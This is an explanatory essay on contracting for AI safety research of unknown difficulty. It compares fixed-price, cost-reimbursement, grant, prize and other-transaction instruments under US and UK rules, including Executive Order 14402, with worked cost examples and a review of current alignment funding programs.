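# Contracts for Buying AI Safety Research When Its Difficulty Is Unknown

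## What is being bought, and why its difficulty matters

AI safety research is technical work meant to reduce the risk that artificial intelligence (AI) causes serious harm. Governments and philanthropic funders pay universities, nonprofits and companies to do some of it, and they have to commit the money before anyone knows what the work will cost or whether it can succeed. A city ordering a bridge can look up what similar bridges cost, but a funder ordering a method for detecting deception in language models has few comparable purchases to consult, and perhaps no supplier could produce a reliable method at any price.

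Buyers of research had this problem long before AI. Section *35.002 General* of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main US rules for federal purchasing, describes most research contracts as aiming at objectives "for which the work or methods cannot be precisely described in advance". The text effective March 13, 2026 adds that some technical approaches offer "little or no early assurance of full success". The model text for an overhaul of these rules, *FAR Overhaul*, omits that passage, but agencies using the model text would still have to make bidders identify the technical uncertainties in a job and propose ways to resolve them.

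### The products

A safety evaluation tests an AI model for abilities or tendencies that affect the risk of serious harm. It is the easiest kind of safety work to write into a contract, because the parties can list the models, the tasks, the number of runs and the delivery date, and the buyer can rerun some of the tests. It is harder to establish whether the tests measure the relevant danger. A low score may mean that the model lacks an ability, or only that the testers used poor methods to draw it out, and the buyer may not be able to tell which from the report.

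Evaluation methods were still unsettled in late 2026. On November 24 CAISSI, the AI testing and standards center at the US standards agency NIST, asked for public comment on a first draft of NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is the extra ability a model gives its user, and "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the US government's official name for AI since September (TechSpot, *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*, 2026). In July NIST had also announced a platform that grades models on exclusive data (Kelley, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, 2026). Exclusive questions make it harder for developers to train on the answers, but they must be questions nobody else has seen, which a buyer cannot verify by inspecting the delivered file.

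An interpretability tool is software that helps people find out how a model's internal workings produce its outputs. A contract can specify which models the software must run on, how fast it must run, and what documentation it must have, but the quality of its explanations is harder to specify. A buyer can plant a known flaw in a model and check whether the tool finds it, but that test doesn't show how the tool would do on a flaw nobody planted. *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, suggests that NIST could start developing standard metrics for interpretability, though it says this may be premature. It also cites the AI industry's projection that reliable understanding of a model's internals could take 5 to 10 years. The memo still lists advance market commitments among the ways to fund the field.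 These are binding promises, made before a product exists, to buy it if it meets a set standard, and it is hard to see how a funder could write one without the missing metrics.

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend. Its product is usually knowledge, such as a training method, a proof, or evidence that a promising idea fails. Buyers can rarely describe the solution in detail beforehand, because finding it is the purpose of the research. The result is also hard to judge on delivery, because a method that works on today's models may not work on the more capable models the buyer wants it for.

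Some survey evidence supports this ordering. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked researchers to rate areas of AI reliability and security work from 1 to 5 on whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. Evaluations of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks averaged 4.33, and evaluations of cyber capabilities and of deception averaged 4.25 each. Eight other areas were rated highly important but out of reach at that level of funding. They were either security engineering or attempts at deep understanding of models, such as extracting knowledge that a model contains but does not output. The exact scores deserve little weight because only three or four people rated each of those evaluation areas, and only 53 of the 515 people invited responded. Most of those invited had written key papers in the areas concerned,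 so they have reason to think their own field is a good use of money.

### Four uncertainties

The most familiar unknown is cost, which depends on how much labor, computing and time a feasible job will take. Estimators normally work from past jobs, but the record here is short. Trout (2025) wrote in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that the science of testing models for dangerous capabilities was at most a year old, and that serious work on the internal mechanisms of neural networks was about five years old. The first figure is debatable, since he cites a 2023 paper on such testing, but even a few more years would give a buyer little price history.

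People easily confuse feasibility with cost. O'Brien and colleagues infer from the low scores for deep understanding of models that the work probably needs larger programs lasting several years. They may be right, but the scores would be just as low if the work were impossible at any budget.

The value of the result is also uncertain. A tool may meet every requirement in the contract but explain only behavior that worries nobody. Or the work may no longer be needed by the time it is delivered. Developers may have changed how they build models, or a rival team may have released an equivalent for free. If the work is a safety test, every new model may pass it, so the score no longer separates safe models from dangerous ones.

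A simple formula shows how these unknowns combine. Let *c* be the expected cost, *p* the probability that the work succeeds, *q* the probability that the need still exists if it does, and *v* the value of a successful result that someone still needs. The purchase pays on average when

*p* × *q* × *v* > *c*

In an invented example, a project costs $2 million and would be worth $20 million if it succeeded and the result were still needed. It has a 30% chance of success and a 60% chance that the need persists. The expected benefit is 0.3 × 0.6 × $20 million = $3.6 million, a gain of $1.6 million after costs. If the true chance of success is 15%, the expected benefit falls to $1.8 million and the buyer loses $0.2 million on average. If the chance of success is still 30% but the cost doubles, the average loss is $0.4 million. Contract terms can decide who pays the extra $2 million if the cost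 doubles. They cannot raise the chance of success when nobody knows how to complete the project, but they can decide who bears the loss and how soon the work stops.

### The legal instruments

US agencies choose among several legal instruments, and Congress distinguished the main ones by purpose. The United States Code's chapter *Using Procurement Contracts and Grant and Cooperative Agreements* (2021) tells an agency to use a *procurement contract* when it mainly wants to acquire property or services for the government's direct benefit or use. An agency that wants to know whether its staff can safely use a particular model is buying such a service. An agency may also use a contract because it judges one appropriate in a specific case, so purpose doesn't strictly determine the choice. For research, the Federal Acquisition Regulation overhaul text keeps a looser form of competition called the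 broad agency announcement. The agency describes a field of interest instead of a defined job, and expert reviewers assess each proposal without having to compare it with the others.

The UK Parliament went further and exempted many research contracts from the main competition rules. The exemption in the *Procurement Act 2023* covers research and development services that an authority intends to benefit the public, provided the contract does not also supply goods or works. According to the UK government's *Guidance* on exempted contracts, an authority can use the exemption to develop technology for the market as a whole, even if it does not need the technology itself. Work on a new interpretability method easily qualifies, but a routine run of an established safety test probably does not, because the exemption requires new knowledge, experimental development or work on prototypes.

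With a *grant*, by contrast, the agency transfers money or something else of value to support or stimulate an activity that the law recognizes as a public purpose, and it does not expect to be substantially involved in the work. The researchers choose their own route and typically owe the funder reports rather than a working product. This suits open-ended alignment research but leaves the funder little say once the money has gone out.

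A *cooperative agreement* has the same purpose as a grant, but the agency expects to be substantially involved. Its staff might, for example, supply restricted test data or help choose the next experiment. The legal test for either instrument does not depend on how difficult the research is. An agency that wants a result for its own use is legally making a purchase, even if the result is nearly impossible to achieve.

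Congress also lets the Defense Department use an *other transaction*, which is legally neither a contract, a grant nor a cooperative agreement. For research, Title 10 of the United States Code allows the department to pay in advance and says it should contribute no more than the other parties where practicable. For prototypes, which can be as modest as a proof of concept, the section *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects* replaces that limit with a list of conditions, and a project needs to meet only one. For example, a project qualifies if a nonprofit research institution or a firm that isn't a usual defense contractor takes a significant part, or if nonfederal sources pay at least a third of the cost. A team that was chosen through a competition and completes the prototype can then receive the production work without a new competition. This gives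 teams a considerable reward for solving a hard problem, but it can also leave the buyer with a single supplier.

With a *prize*, the agency announces a problem, participants develop solutions, and the agency rewards the best ones (US General Services Administration, *Prize competitions*). The United States Code's section *Prize competitions* requires the agency to publish the amount and the basis for choosing a winner, and to have the whole cash purse appropriated or committed in writing before it announces the contest. The agency also gains no rights in a participant's intellectual property without written consent, so it may have to negotiate a license if it wants to use the winning tool and not just learn that someone can build it.

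The choice of instrument leaves much of the pricing undecided. Under a procurement contract, the buyer can pay a fixed sum or reimburse the supplier's costs. Private foundations, which these statutes do not bind, can write either arrangement into a grant.

### Moral hazard, adverse selection and hold-up

Moral hazard arises when the buyer cannot see how hard or how well the seller works. Trout uses the term in its insurance sense, for the drop in care that follows when an insurer takes over a risk. A homeowner who pays a painter by the hour and spends the day at the office learns little about how the painter used the time, but at least knows roughly how long a room takes. Moral hazard is worse in research. When a laboratory reports slow progress on a problem of unknown difficulty, the funder cannot tell whether the problem is hard or the researchers put in little effort.

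Adverse selection arises when one party to a contract knows something relevant, such as the likely cost, that the other does not. A restaurant that charges one price for unlimited food attracts people with large appetites. If the owner raises the price to cover them, light eaters go elsewhere and the average appetite rises again. A funder who offers one flat price for an evaluation may likewise attract suppliers who plan a cheap, shallow test, while those who would do it thoroughly decline. Asking bidders to list their technical uncertainties only partly helps, because a candid bidder can look less competent than one who keeps quiet.

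Hold-up happens when one side of a deal exploits the other's sunk investment, meaning money already spent on something worth little outside the deal. A builder who has torn out a family's kitchen can demand more to finish the job, because finding another builder would leave the family without a kitchen for months. A supplier can do the same to an agency that has built its testing around the supplier's software. An agency can also hold up a supplier. If a small laboratory has spent a year adapting its methods to one agency's secret systems, it has no other customer for that work, so the agency can push for a lower price.

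### Why governments pay, and who buys

AI developers do safety research of their own, so a government needs a reason to pay for more. The standard reason is that a private firm cannot capture all the benefits. Once a firm publishes a way to detect a dangerous flaw, its competitors can use it without paying, and people who never bought the firm's product are safer too. Economists call something a public good when one person's use leaves no less for others and people who don't pay are hard to exclude. Trout argues that safety research is close to a public good, because much of it consists of ideas, which spread easily, and the developer has to pay the costs up front. Firms racing for market share will tend to neglect work on rare catastrophes, which brings them no dependable commercial advantage.

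The argument does not apply to all safety work. Firms have put great effort into reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, presumably because it improves their products. The case for public money is strongest for exploratory research. The size of the shortfall is unclear. Trout cites press reports of rushed evaluations and a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts wanted safety research to have higher priority, but neither measures the missing spending. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, favors mandatory insurance as a partial remedy but still regards public grants as essential.

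The public buyers are mostly specialized institutes and research agencies. In the UK, they include the AI Security Institute (AISI) and ARIA, which funds high-risk research. In the US, CAISI works on evaluation, and the Federation of American Scientists memo proposes funding interpretability through the defense research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation. Foundations such as Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, make grants for all three kinds of work.

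### Five ways to buy

A buyer can agree to a fixed price for a promised result, leaving the supplier to bear most or all of any overrun. It can pay for effort, by repaying the supplier's costs or buying a stated amount of work, and accept the risk that the effort fails. It can hand control to a program manager, an official who picks projects, sets their goals and may redirect or stop them as results come in. It can pay only for results, through a prize or an advance market commitment, and leave suppliers to finance their own attempts. Or it can build the capability in a public or standing institution, whose researchers can start on each new question without a new contract. The United States Code, for example, allows the Defense Department to carry out research with its own employees.

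## The case for fixing the price

A contractor working at a fixed price keeps whatever it saves, so it has a reason to look for savings. Supporters of fixed prices base much of their case on this incentive. President Trump made fixed-price contracts the default in federal procurement on April 30, 2026, when he signed Executive Order 14402. The order, *Promoting Efficiency, Accountability, and Performance in Federal Contracting*, says that cost-reimbursement contracts, which repay a contractor's allowable costs and usually add a fee, offer "little incentive to control costs".

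### What the buyer gains

Suppose a laboratory agrees to test 20 models for $2 million and plans to pay specialists to grade every answer by hand. Halfway through, its staff find that software can grade most of the answers just as well, which saves $400,000. Under a fixed-price contract, the laboratory keeps that money. If the buyer were repaying costs plus a fixed fee, the buyer would keep it, so the laboratory would have little financial reason to look for the cheaper method. A fixed price gives the laboratory that reason even if the buyer doesn't know the method exists, which is an advantage when the supplier understands the work much better than the buyer does.

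Fixed prices also let a buyer commit its whole budget. A funder with $20 million can sign ten fixed-price contracts at $2 million each and know that the money will cover them. If it instead reimbursed costs and set aside enough to cover a 30% overrun on every contract, it could sign only seven. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of fixed prices, because bidders usually charge more to take on the risk of an overrun.

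Holbrook argues in *The Fixed Price Push Is Really a Scope Discipline Problem* that whether the buyer has decided what it wants may matter more than who bears the risk, which gets most of the attention. No sensible supplier will quote a firm price for finding out whether a model is dangerous, so a buyer who wants one must first choose the models, the dangers, the number of attempts and the evidence that would settle the matter. Officials who disagree about any of these will find out before they have spent anything. If the contract instead repays the supplier's costs, the buyer can put those choices off, and the supplier may end up making them. Requiring officials to specify the work can also do harm, because they will tend to choose what they can count. A contract for 5,000 test runs is easy to write and enforce, but 500 well-chosen runs might reveal more.

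Small suppliers may also find a fixed price easier to accept. Under the current US model text, an agency may repay costs only if the contractor's accounting system can separate that contract's costs from its other costs, and the agency must assign someone to monitor performance and cost controls. A six-person nonprofit funded by grants may have no such system. Under a firm fixed price, it sends a report and an invoice, and nobody has to audit its payroll to calculate the payment.

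The order offers little evidence. Its one large figure is the roughly $120 billion that agencies committed to cost-reimbursement consulting contracts in fiscal year 2024, but that total does not show how much of the work agencies could have bought for less at a fixed price. Earlier shifts toward fixed prices and NASA's commercial programs are better tests of the claim.

### The firm fixed price

The Congressional Research Service's *Types of Federal Procurement Contracts* (2026) explains that contract types differ in how much cost risk each side carries and in the rewards they offer for controlling costs. Under a *firm fixed price*, the contractor carries all of the cost risk, because its profit is the price minus the actual cost. At a price of $11 million, the contractor earns $2 million if the work costs $9 million and loses $2 million if it costs $13 million.

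Some fixed-price contracts include an *economic price adjustment*, a clause that changes the price when, for example, wages or material costs change. An evaluator whose largest expense is computing might want similar protection. According to the National Law Review's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Implements Fixed-Price Contracting Preference Under FAR Part 16* (2026), the revised US Federal Acquisition Regulation narrows the use of these clauses, and the contracting officer must now determine that one is necessary. Even with such a clause, the contractor would still pay for its own bad estimate, such as when a test needs three times as many runs as the contractor expected.

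### Sharing an overrun

A *fixed-price incentive contract* softens the bargain without removing the limit on what the buyer pays. The parties agree on a target cost, a target profit, the contractor's share of any saving or overrun, and a ceiling price. Below the ceiling,

profit = target profit + contractor's share × (target cost − actual cost)

and the buyer pays the actual cost plus that profit. Suppose the target cost is $10 million, the target profit $1 million, the contractor's share 30% and the ceiling $12 million. If the work actually costs $11 million, the profit is $1 million + 0.3 × (−$1 million) = $0.7 million, and the price is $11.7 million. The $1 million overrun has cost the buyer $0.7 million and the contractor $0.3 million.

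With cost *C* in millions of dollars, the price in this example is

*C* + 1 + 0.3 × (10 − *C*) = 4 + 0.7*C*

This reaches the $12 million ceiling when *C* is about 11.43. Above that point the contractor bears every extra dollar of cost. Its profit is about $0.57 million at that point and falls to zero when the total cost reaches $12 million, after which it loses money. The table compares these terms with a firm price of $11 million, the target cost plus the target profit.

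| Actual cost | Buyer pays under the incentive contract | Contractor's profit under the incentive contract | Contractor's profit at a firm $11 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8 million | $9.6 million | $1.6 million | $3 million |
| $10 million | $11 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| $11 million | $11.7 million | $0.7 million | $0 |
| $12 million | $12 million | $0 | −$1 million |
| $13 million | $12 million | −$1 million | −$2 million |

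If the contractor's share is 100%, the formula becomes a firm fixed price. If it is zero, the contractor gets its costs plus a fixed fee until the price reaches the ceiling. The best share depends on how well each side can bear risk and on what each knows about the job.

The sharing formula also makes an inflated estimate less rewarding. Suppose the contractor talks the buyer into a target cost of $11 million for work that will cost $10 million, and the target profit stays the same. The contractor gains 30% of the extra $1 million, or $0.3 million, whereas under a firm fixed price it would gain the full $1 million. The drawback is that the buyer has to verify the actual cost before it knows what it owes, so a small nonprofit that cannot produce auditable accounts for a cost-reimbursement contract will struggle with this type of contract too.

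### Executive Order 14402 and its guidance

In the order, Trump told agencies to use fixed-price contracts as far as the law allows. A contracting officer who wants any other type must justify it in writing to the agency head. The agency head must also approve it in writing if the contract is worth more than $100 million at the Defense Department, $35 million at NASA, $25 million at the Department of Homeland Security or $10 million at any other agency.

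He also gave agency heads 90 days to review their ten largest non-fixed-price contracts and, where practicable, seek to renegotiate them toward fixed prices. The law firm Jenner & Block, in *The Fix Is In*, asked whether agencies would try to convert existing contracts without the contractor's agreement. Research contracts are exempt from this review. Agency heads must also report twice a year to the White House budget office on the non-fixed-price contracts they approve. The law firm Schwabe, in *Fixed Price First*, predicts that this will push contracting officers toward fixed prices even on contracts too small to need approval. That seems likely, since officers rarely have to defend choosing the default.

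Four senior procurement officials set out the detailed rules in a memorandum dated June 25, *Agency Implementation of Executive Order 14402* (Rhodes, Tenaglia and colleagues, 2026). They asked agencies to adopt new model text by July 15. The new text keeps the order's dollar figures but departs from the order in ways that affect anyone buying safety research.

The largest difference concerns research contracts. The order exempts them from the agency head's approval but not from the written justification. Read literally, it still requires an officer who reimburses a university's costs for interpretability research to justify that choice to the agency head in writing. Rhodes and colleagues exempt research contracts from the justification too. The officer must still record the reasons for the contract type in the acquisition plan or the contract file, and for research this applies even to firm-fixed-price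 contracts.

The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Efficiency, Accountability, and Performance in Federal Contracting* makes the exemption even less clear. It describes the exemption as covering "research and development for major systems acquisition", which might include software for a new fighter aircraft but not a university's work on detecting deception in language models. The order's wording allows this narrow reading or a broader one. Rhodes and colleagues list research and the early development of major systems as separate exceptions, which removes the ambiguity for an agency that uses their text.

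The guidance is stricter about *level-of-effort contracts*, which buy a stated amount of work over a stated time. One version pays a fixed sum, and the Federal Acquisition Regulation classes it as a fixed-price contract. Since the order adopts the regulation's definition, an agency could have argued that this version needed no special permission. The guidance puts it under the same approval rule as cost reimbursement. That fits the purpose of the order, because the contractor earns the fixed price by working the agreed hours, even if it finds nothing.

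The officials also changed the threshold slightly. The order requires the agency head's approval for contracts that "exceed" $10 million, while the model text requires it for contracts "at or above" that amount. A contract worth exactly $10 million would therefore need approval only under the model text.

An executive order ranks above guidance, but agencies have good reason to follow the model text. They can adopt it unchanged without consulting the Federal Acquisition Regulatory Council, which writes the regulation, but they generally need the council's approval to depart from it. The council published a proposed rule covering contract types and research contracting on September 18, three weeks after the order's deadline for proposing amendments. Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026), a law firm's analysis, reports that comments were due by October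 19 and that the council gave no date for a final rule. The scope of the research exemption could therefore still change.

### Buying $10 million of evaluations

The rules matter most for safety evaluations, which can be either research or a service. A civilian agency such as the Commerce Department, NIST's parent, might want to spend $10 million on testing a set of new models. If it treats the work as a service and agrees to a firm fixed price, it needs no justification under the order. Bidders then need requirements specific enough for them to price the work.

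If the agency would rather pay $10 million for a year of specialists' time because it doesn't know what they will find, the contract reaches the threshold at which the agency head must approve a written justification before the agency invites bids. The agency head may delegate this approval only to the chief acquisition officer or another senior official who is not a career civil servant. The contracting officer must explain why a firm fixed price won't do, whether the agency has the staff to manage the alternative, and how it plans to move the same work to firm fixed prices in future. For a fixed payment for effort, the officer must also have reasonable assurance that less effort would not achieve the intended result, which nobody can say much about when the difficulty is unknown.

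The compromise described above might also fall under the approval rule. Rhodes and colleagues say explicitly that fixed-price incentive contracts are exempt if their rewards depend only on factors other than cost, such as speed or quality, which implies that a contract sharing overruns needs a justification at the threshold. The National Law Review makes the same distinction and predicts that agencies will make more use of incentives tied to performance. This is awkward for safety evaluations, because the quality of a test is harder to measure than its cost. If the agency decides that the evaluations are a commercial service, like those testing companies sell to AI developers, it may not reimburse costs at all.

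An agency that wants to pay for effort has a reason to call the work research, because research is exempt from the approval requirement. As with the UK's exemption for research, the label fits new methods much better than routine runs of established tests. Many contracts will include both, and an agency can price the two parts separately. Under the guidance, only the part without a true fixed price counts toward the threshold, so a contract with $6 million of standard tests at a firm price and $4 million of open-ended probing would not need the agency head's approval, even if the whole contract were classed as a service.

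Choosing a contract without a fixed price can delay the work. Wiley's *FAR Council Updates Class Deviation Text for Part 16* (2026) warns that contractors may wait longer for invitations to bid and for awards while agency heads consider the justifications for such contracts. A few months' delay would matter little for a warehouse, but if a developer replaces its model twice a year, an evaluation of that model may be out of date before the work begins.

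### Padded bids and missing bidders

Critics of fixed prices object that bidders who cannot estimate a job's cost will add a large margin or decline to bid. Morgan Lewis' *Fixed-Price Contracting Is Becoming the Default* (2026), written for contractors, warns that firms selling complex, evolving or customized services may have to rethink their pricing and bidding at once. Most safety work has at least one of these traits.

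Suppose a nonprofit thinks an evaluation is equally likely to cost $8 million, if its existing test software works on the new models, or $14 million, if it has to rebuild the software. The average is $11 million. But at a firm price of $11 million, the nonprofit has a 50% chance of losing $3 million, and it has only $1 million in reserve, so the lowest price it can safely accept is $13 million. That is $2 million more than the average cost, and the buyer will refuse to pay it if the evaluation is worth only $12 million to them.

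Supporters reply that the buyer has tried to price too much at once. Rhodes and colleagues tell agencies that cannot fix the price of a whole contract to consider fixing part of it, and the National Law Review expects agencies to break more jobs into separately priced deliverables. In the example, the buyer could pay $1 million for a trial of the software on one of the new models. If the trial succeeds, the nonprofit can finish the job for another $7 million, and the buyer gets something worth $12 million for a total of $8 million. If it fails, finishing would cost another $13 million, so the buyer stops, having lost $1 million. The buyer gains $1.5 million on average (0.5 × $4 million − 0.5 × $1 million) from a job that nobody could have sold it at a single price, and the nonprofit never risks its reserve.

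This is a good answer when a cheap trial can resolve the uncertainty, as it can for many evaluations. These evaluations also recur with each new model, so buyer and supplier build up a price history. The model text warns agencies not to keep reimbursing costs for long once experience allows firmer pricing. An agency might reasonably pay for effort in the first round of a new kind of test and ask for a firm price by the third.

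But splitting the job gives up some of the benefit of a fixed price, because the buyer no longer knows at the start whether it will spend $1 million or $8 million. The padding disappears largely because the buyer now bears the risk that the nonprofit was charging for. The nonprofit also finishes the trial knowing more than its rivals about what the rest should cost. It may then ask for $9 million when $7 million would do, unless the buyer has paid for a trial report good enough to let others bid.

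The reply is weaker for alignment research and the more ambitious interpretability work, where each step depends on the results of the last, so a buyer cannot list the pieces in advance, let alone price them. A supplier could deliver every piece the buyer managed to price, on time and within budget, and the buyer might still have no reliable way to detect deception.

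## The case for paying for effort

When nobody can price the work, a buyer can pay competent people for their time and carry the risk itself. The evaluation discussed earlier was equally likely to cost $8 million or $14 million. The nonprofit needed a firm price of $13 million, but the buyer would pay at most $12 million. If the buyer instead repays the actual cost and adds a fee of $0.5 million, it pays either $8.5 million or $14.5 million, an average of $11.5 million. That average is below the buyer's $12 million limit, so the purchase is worthwhile on average, although the buyer loses $2.5 million on it half the time.

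An agency with hundreds of contracts can absorb that loss more easily than a small nonprofit. But the calculation uses the same job cost for both contracts, and a supplier that gets its costs back has less reason to keep them down. If the average cost rises by more than $0.5 million, or about 5%, the buyer's gain disappears. If it rises by more than $1.5 million, even the padded firm price would have been cheaper.

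Paying for effort also lets a team change its plan without renegotiating the price. The economists Bajari and Tadelis emphasize this advantage for complex jobs. If a method for detecting deception fails in the second month, the researchers can try another in the third. Under a fixed price for a specified method, they would have to finish the failed one or ask the buyer to amend the contract.

### Three kinds of fee

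US agencies use three main kinds of cost-reimbursement contract with a fee. In each, the parties estimate the total cost at the start. The buyer doesn't have to pay more than the estimate unless it agrees to raise the estimate, but the contractor may stop once it has spent that amount, whether or not it has produced anything useful.

Under *cost plus fixed fee*, the fee stays the same whatever the work costs. If the estimated cost is $10 million and the fee is $0.7 million, the contractor earns that fee whether it spends $8 million or, with the buyer's agreement, $13 million. Congress bans federal contracts that set the fee as a percentage of actual cost because the contractor would earn more by spending more, an incentive that a fixed fee removes.

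*Cost plus incentive fee* rewards the contractor for keeping costs down. The fee follows the same sharing formula as in a fixed-price incentive contract, but with a minimum and a maximum fee instead of a ceiling price. Suppose the target cost is $10 million, the target fee $0.7 million, the contractor's share 20% and the minimum fee $0.2 million. At an actual cost of $11 million, the fee falls to $0.5 million. At $13 million, the formula would give $0.1 million, so the contractor gets the minimum and the buyer pays $13.2 million in total. The contractor loses some of its fee but never has to cover the overrun itself.

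Under a *cost plus award fee* contract, officials set part of the fee by judging the work, usually at regular intervals, on its quality, timeliness, management and similar criteria. A contract might guarantee a fee of $0.2 million and offer up to $0.8 million more. If officials award $0.6 million of the additional amount, the total fee is $0.8 million. This lets officials reward a thoughtful evaluation that a formula would miss, provided they can recognize one.

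For research of unknown difficulty, the fixed fee is often the most sensible of the three. A sharing formula needs a credible target cost, and without one the contractor's fee depends largely on luck in the original estimate.

Research grants are looser still. They typically require researchers only to report on their work, and they normally carry no fee. A university can accept these terms because it wants the research anyway and the grant pays the salaries.

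### Why early failure should be affordable

A funder who pays for time may still get safe, familiar work. *Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) models this problem with a worker who can idle, use a known method (*exploitation*) or try a new one (*exploration*). The funder sees whether the work succeeds but not which option the worker chose.

The model has two periods. Let *k* be the known method's chance of success, *n* the new method's expected chance on the first try, and *s* its expected chance after one success. Manso assumes that *n* is less than *k* and *k* is less than *s*, so the new method looks worse until it has worked once. The explorer tries it in the first period, keeps it after a success and goes back to the known method after a failure. If every success is worth the same, exploring yields at least as many expected successes as sticking with the known method when

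*n* ≥ *k* / (1 + *s* − *k*)

Suppose the known method works half the time. The new one has an even chance of being worthless and an even chance of working 80% of the time. Then *n* is 0.4, and *s* is 0.8 because one success rules out the worthless case. Exploring is worthwhile because *n* exceeds the threshold of 0.5 / 1.3, or about 0.385. Over two periods, exploring yields 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.02 expected successes, against 1.00 for the known method. The gain grows with the number of periods because the worker can use the discovery for longer. Over ten periods, the same plan yields 5.98 expected successes against 5.

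Now suppose the funder ends a two-year grant if the first year fails, and the researcher wants as many successes as possible. The known method yields 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 expected successes, while the new one yields 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.72. The researcher chooses the known method, even though the funder would have done better with the new one and a guaranteed second year.

Manso's best contract for exploration pays nothing extra for an early success, because the known method is more likely to produce one. It pays for two successes in a row and for a success that follows a failure, so someone who fails and then succeeds earns more than someone who succeeds and then fails. In the example, the new method is 1.28 times as likely as the known one to produce two successes and 1.2 times as likely to produce an early failure. Two successes are therefore the stronger sign that the researcher explored,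 so the funder rewards them. For more radical projects, where early failure is the stronger sign, the best contract may pay for it.

The funder has to commit to these terms at the start. A series of one-period contracts makes exploration more expensive and sometimes impossible to induce, because no single contract can reward what happens later. The worker also needs prompt feedback to know when to switch methods. The threat of ending the contract discourages idleness but also makes the known method more attractive.

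None of this supports paying for hours alone, because in the model both methods take effort and a worker on a flat wage would idle. In a laboratory experiment that Manso cites, people who were not penalized for early failure and were rewarded for later success explored more than people on a fixed wage, and more often found a new business strategy. The model therefore supports a long grant with a reward at the end, such as a generous renewal. It also assumes that the funder can recognize success, which is a large assumption for alignment research.

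### The Howard Hughes investigators

The best-known test in real laboratories comes from biology. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, in *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), studied scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private US research funder, had appointed as investigators. The institute funded people instead of particular projects, for five years at a time. Its first review was lenient, and it phased out funding over two years for anyone it did not renew. A typical grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research funder, lasted about three years, paid for a defined project and ended abruptly if it was not renewed.

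The study compared 73 investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes and typically relied on NIH grants. Because the institute had not chosen its investigators at random, the economists gave more weight to prizewinners whose earlier records resembled those of the investigators, then compared how each group's output changed over time.

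Appointment raised the investigators' total number of papers by 39%, and their number in the top 1% by citations by 96%. They also published 35% more flops, meaning papers that, adjusted for age, drew fewer citations than their least-cited work from before the appointment. The economists read the increase in flops as a sign that the investigators were taking bigger risks. This is weak evidence, because publishing 39% more papers of every kind would produce roughly that many extra flops anyway. The 96% increase in top papers is harder to explain by higher output alone.

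The weighting could not remove every difference between the groups. The institute may have picked scientists who were about to do their best work, for reasons that didn't show in their publications. It also gave its investigators prestige, generous budgets, longer terms and better feedback, so the study cannot separate the effects of these from the effect of tolerating failure. The investigators were elite biologists with strong records, so the results may not apply to an alignment funder who gives an untested team five years of freedom. Citations may also be a poor guide to whether a safety method works.

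### What alignment funders offer now

The largest recent government-led program is the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) launched in July 2025 with more than £15 million from a coalition of governments, companies and philanthropies. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that more than 800 teams applied, 101 were shortlisted and 60 received grants, so fewer than one applicant in 13 succeeded. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* put the funding at £27 million in February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and counted grantees in eight countries. AISI's *The Alignment Project* now lists over £27 million for over 60 projects, an average of about £450,000 each. Individual grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million.

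*The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), sets out terms that closely resemble cost reimbursement without a fee. It promises to cover all eligible costs and recommends projects of 6 to 24 months. AISI normally pays monthly in arrears, after the team submits a report on its milestones, and it wants a full audit trail for staff time. A small nonprofit therefore has to pay its researchers before the money arrives, although AISI may make one advance payment in exceptional cases.

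The researchers bear some of the risk. Extra money is not guaranteed, and if a team cannot complete its project, the funders may stop paying or ask for a partial refund unless the team has valid reasons. Since a research paper counts as a deliverable, a team that shows its idea doesn't work can still complete the project. The funding agreement also ends if the lead researcher moves to another university, so AISI, unlike the Howard Hughes institute, funds a project at a particular place.

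Some awards are too short by the standard of Manso's model. CIFAR, a Canadian research organization in the coalition, funded four projects with $165,000 for one year, with a possible extension for a second. A team that spends the first months recruiting will have little to show when it asks for the extension, which gives it a reason to choose low-risk research.

Philanthropic funders offer larger sums and, in some cases, more time. Schmidt Sciences, for example, invited proposals in 2026 for one- to three-year grants of either up to $1 million or between $1 million and $5 million. It warns applicants in *The Science of Trustworthy AI Research Agenda* (2026) that it does not guarantee extra time, even when a project needs no extra money.

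Coefficient Giving has grown much faster. In 2025, when it was called Open Philanthropy, it expected to spend roughly $40 million over five months through *A Call for AI Safety Research*, on anything from credits for using AI models to founding new organizations. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the organization committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and building up the field, and is on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the official who investigates it.

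Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, $160 million to a new alignment research organization called Resolution, shows how far a funder can go in paying for effort. Resolution, led by Geoffrey Irving, received $108 million as a base sum. Its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* explains that the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the work needs. Both conditions concern what goes into the research. Resolution also aims to find evidence of why alignment is hard, so it could meet its own goals without producing a method that works.

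### What keeps researchers working

The obvious objection is that the buyer pays for effort whatever it yields. Award fees were supposed to solve this, but their record at the US Defense Department is discouraging. For *Defense Acquisitions* (2005), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, examined 93 of the department's award-fee and incentive-fee contracts. It estimated that the department had paid $8 billion in award fees across the wider group of contracts, however the programs turned out. The median contractor received 90% of the available award fee. On about half of the award-fee contracts, officials gave contractors a second chance to earn fees they had missed.

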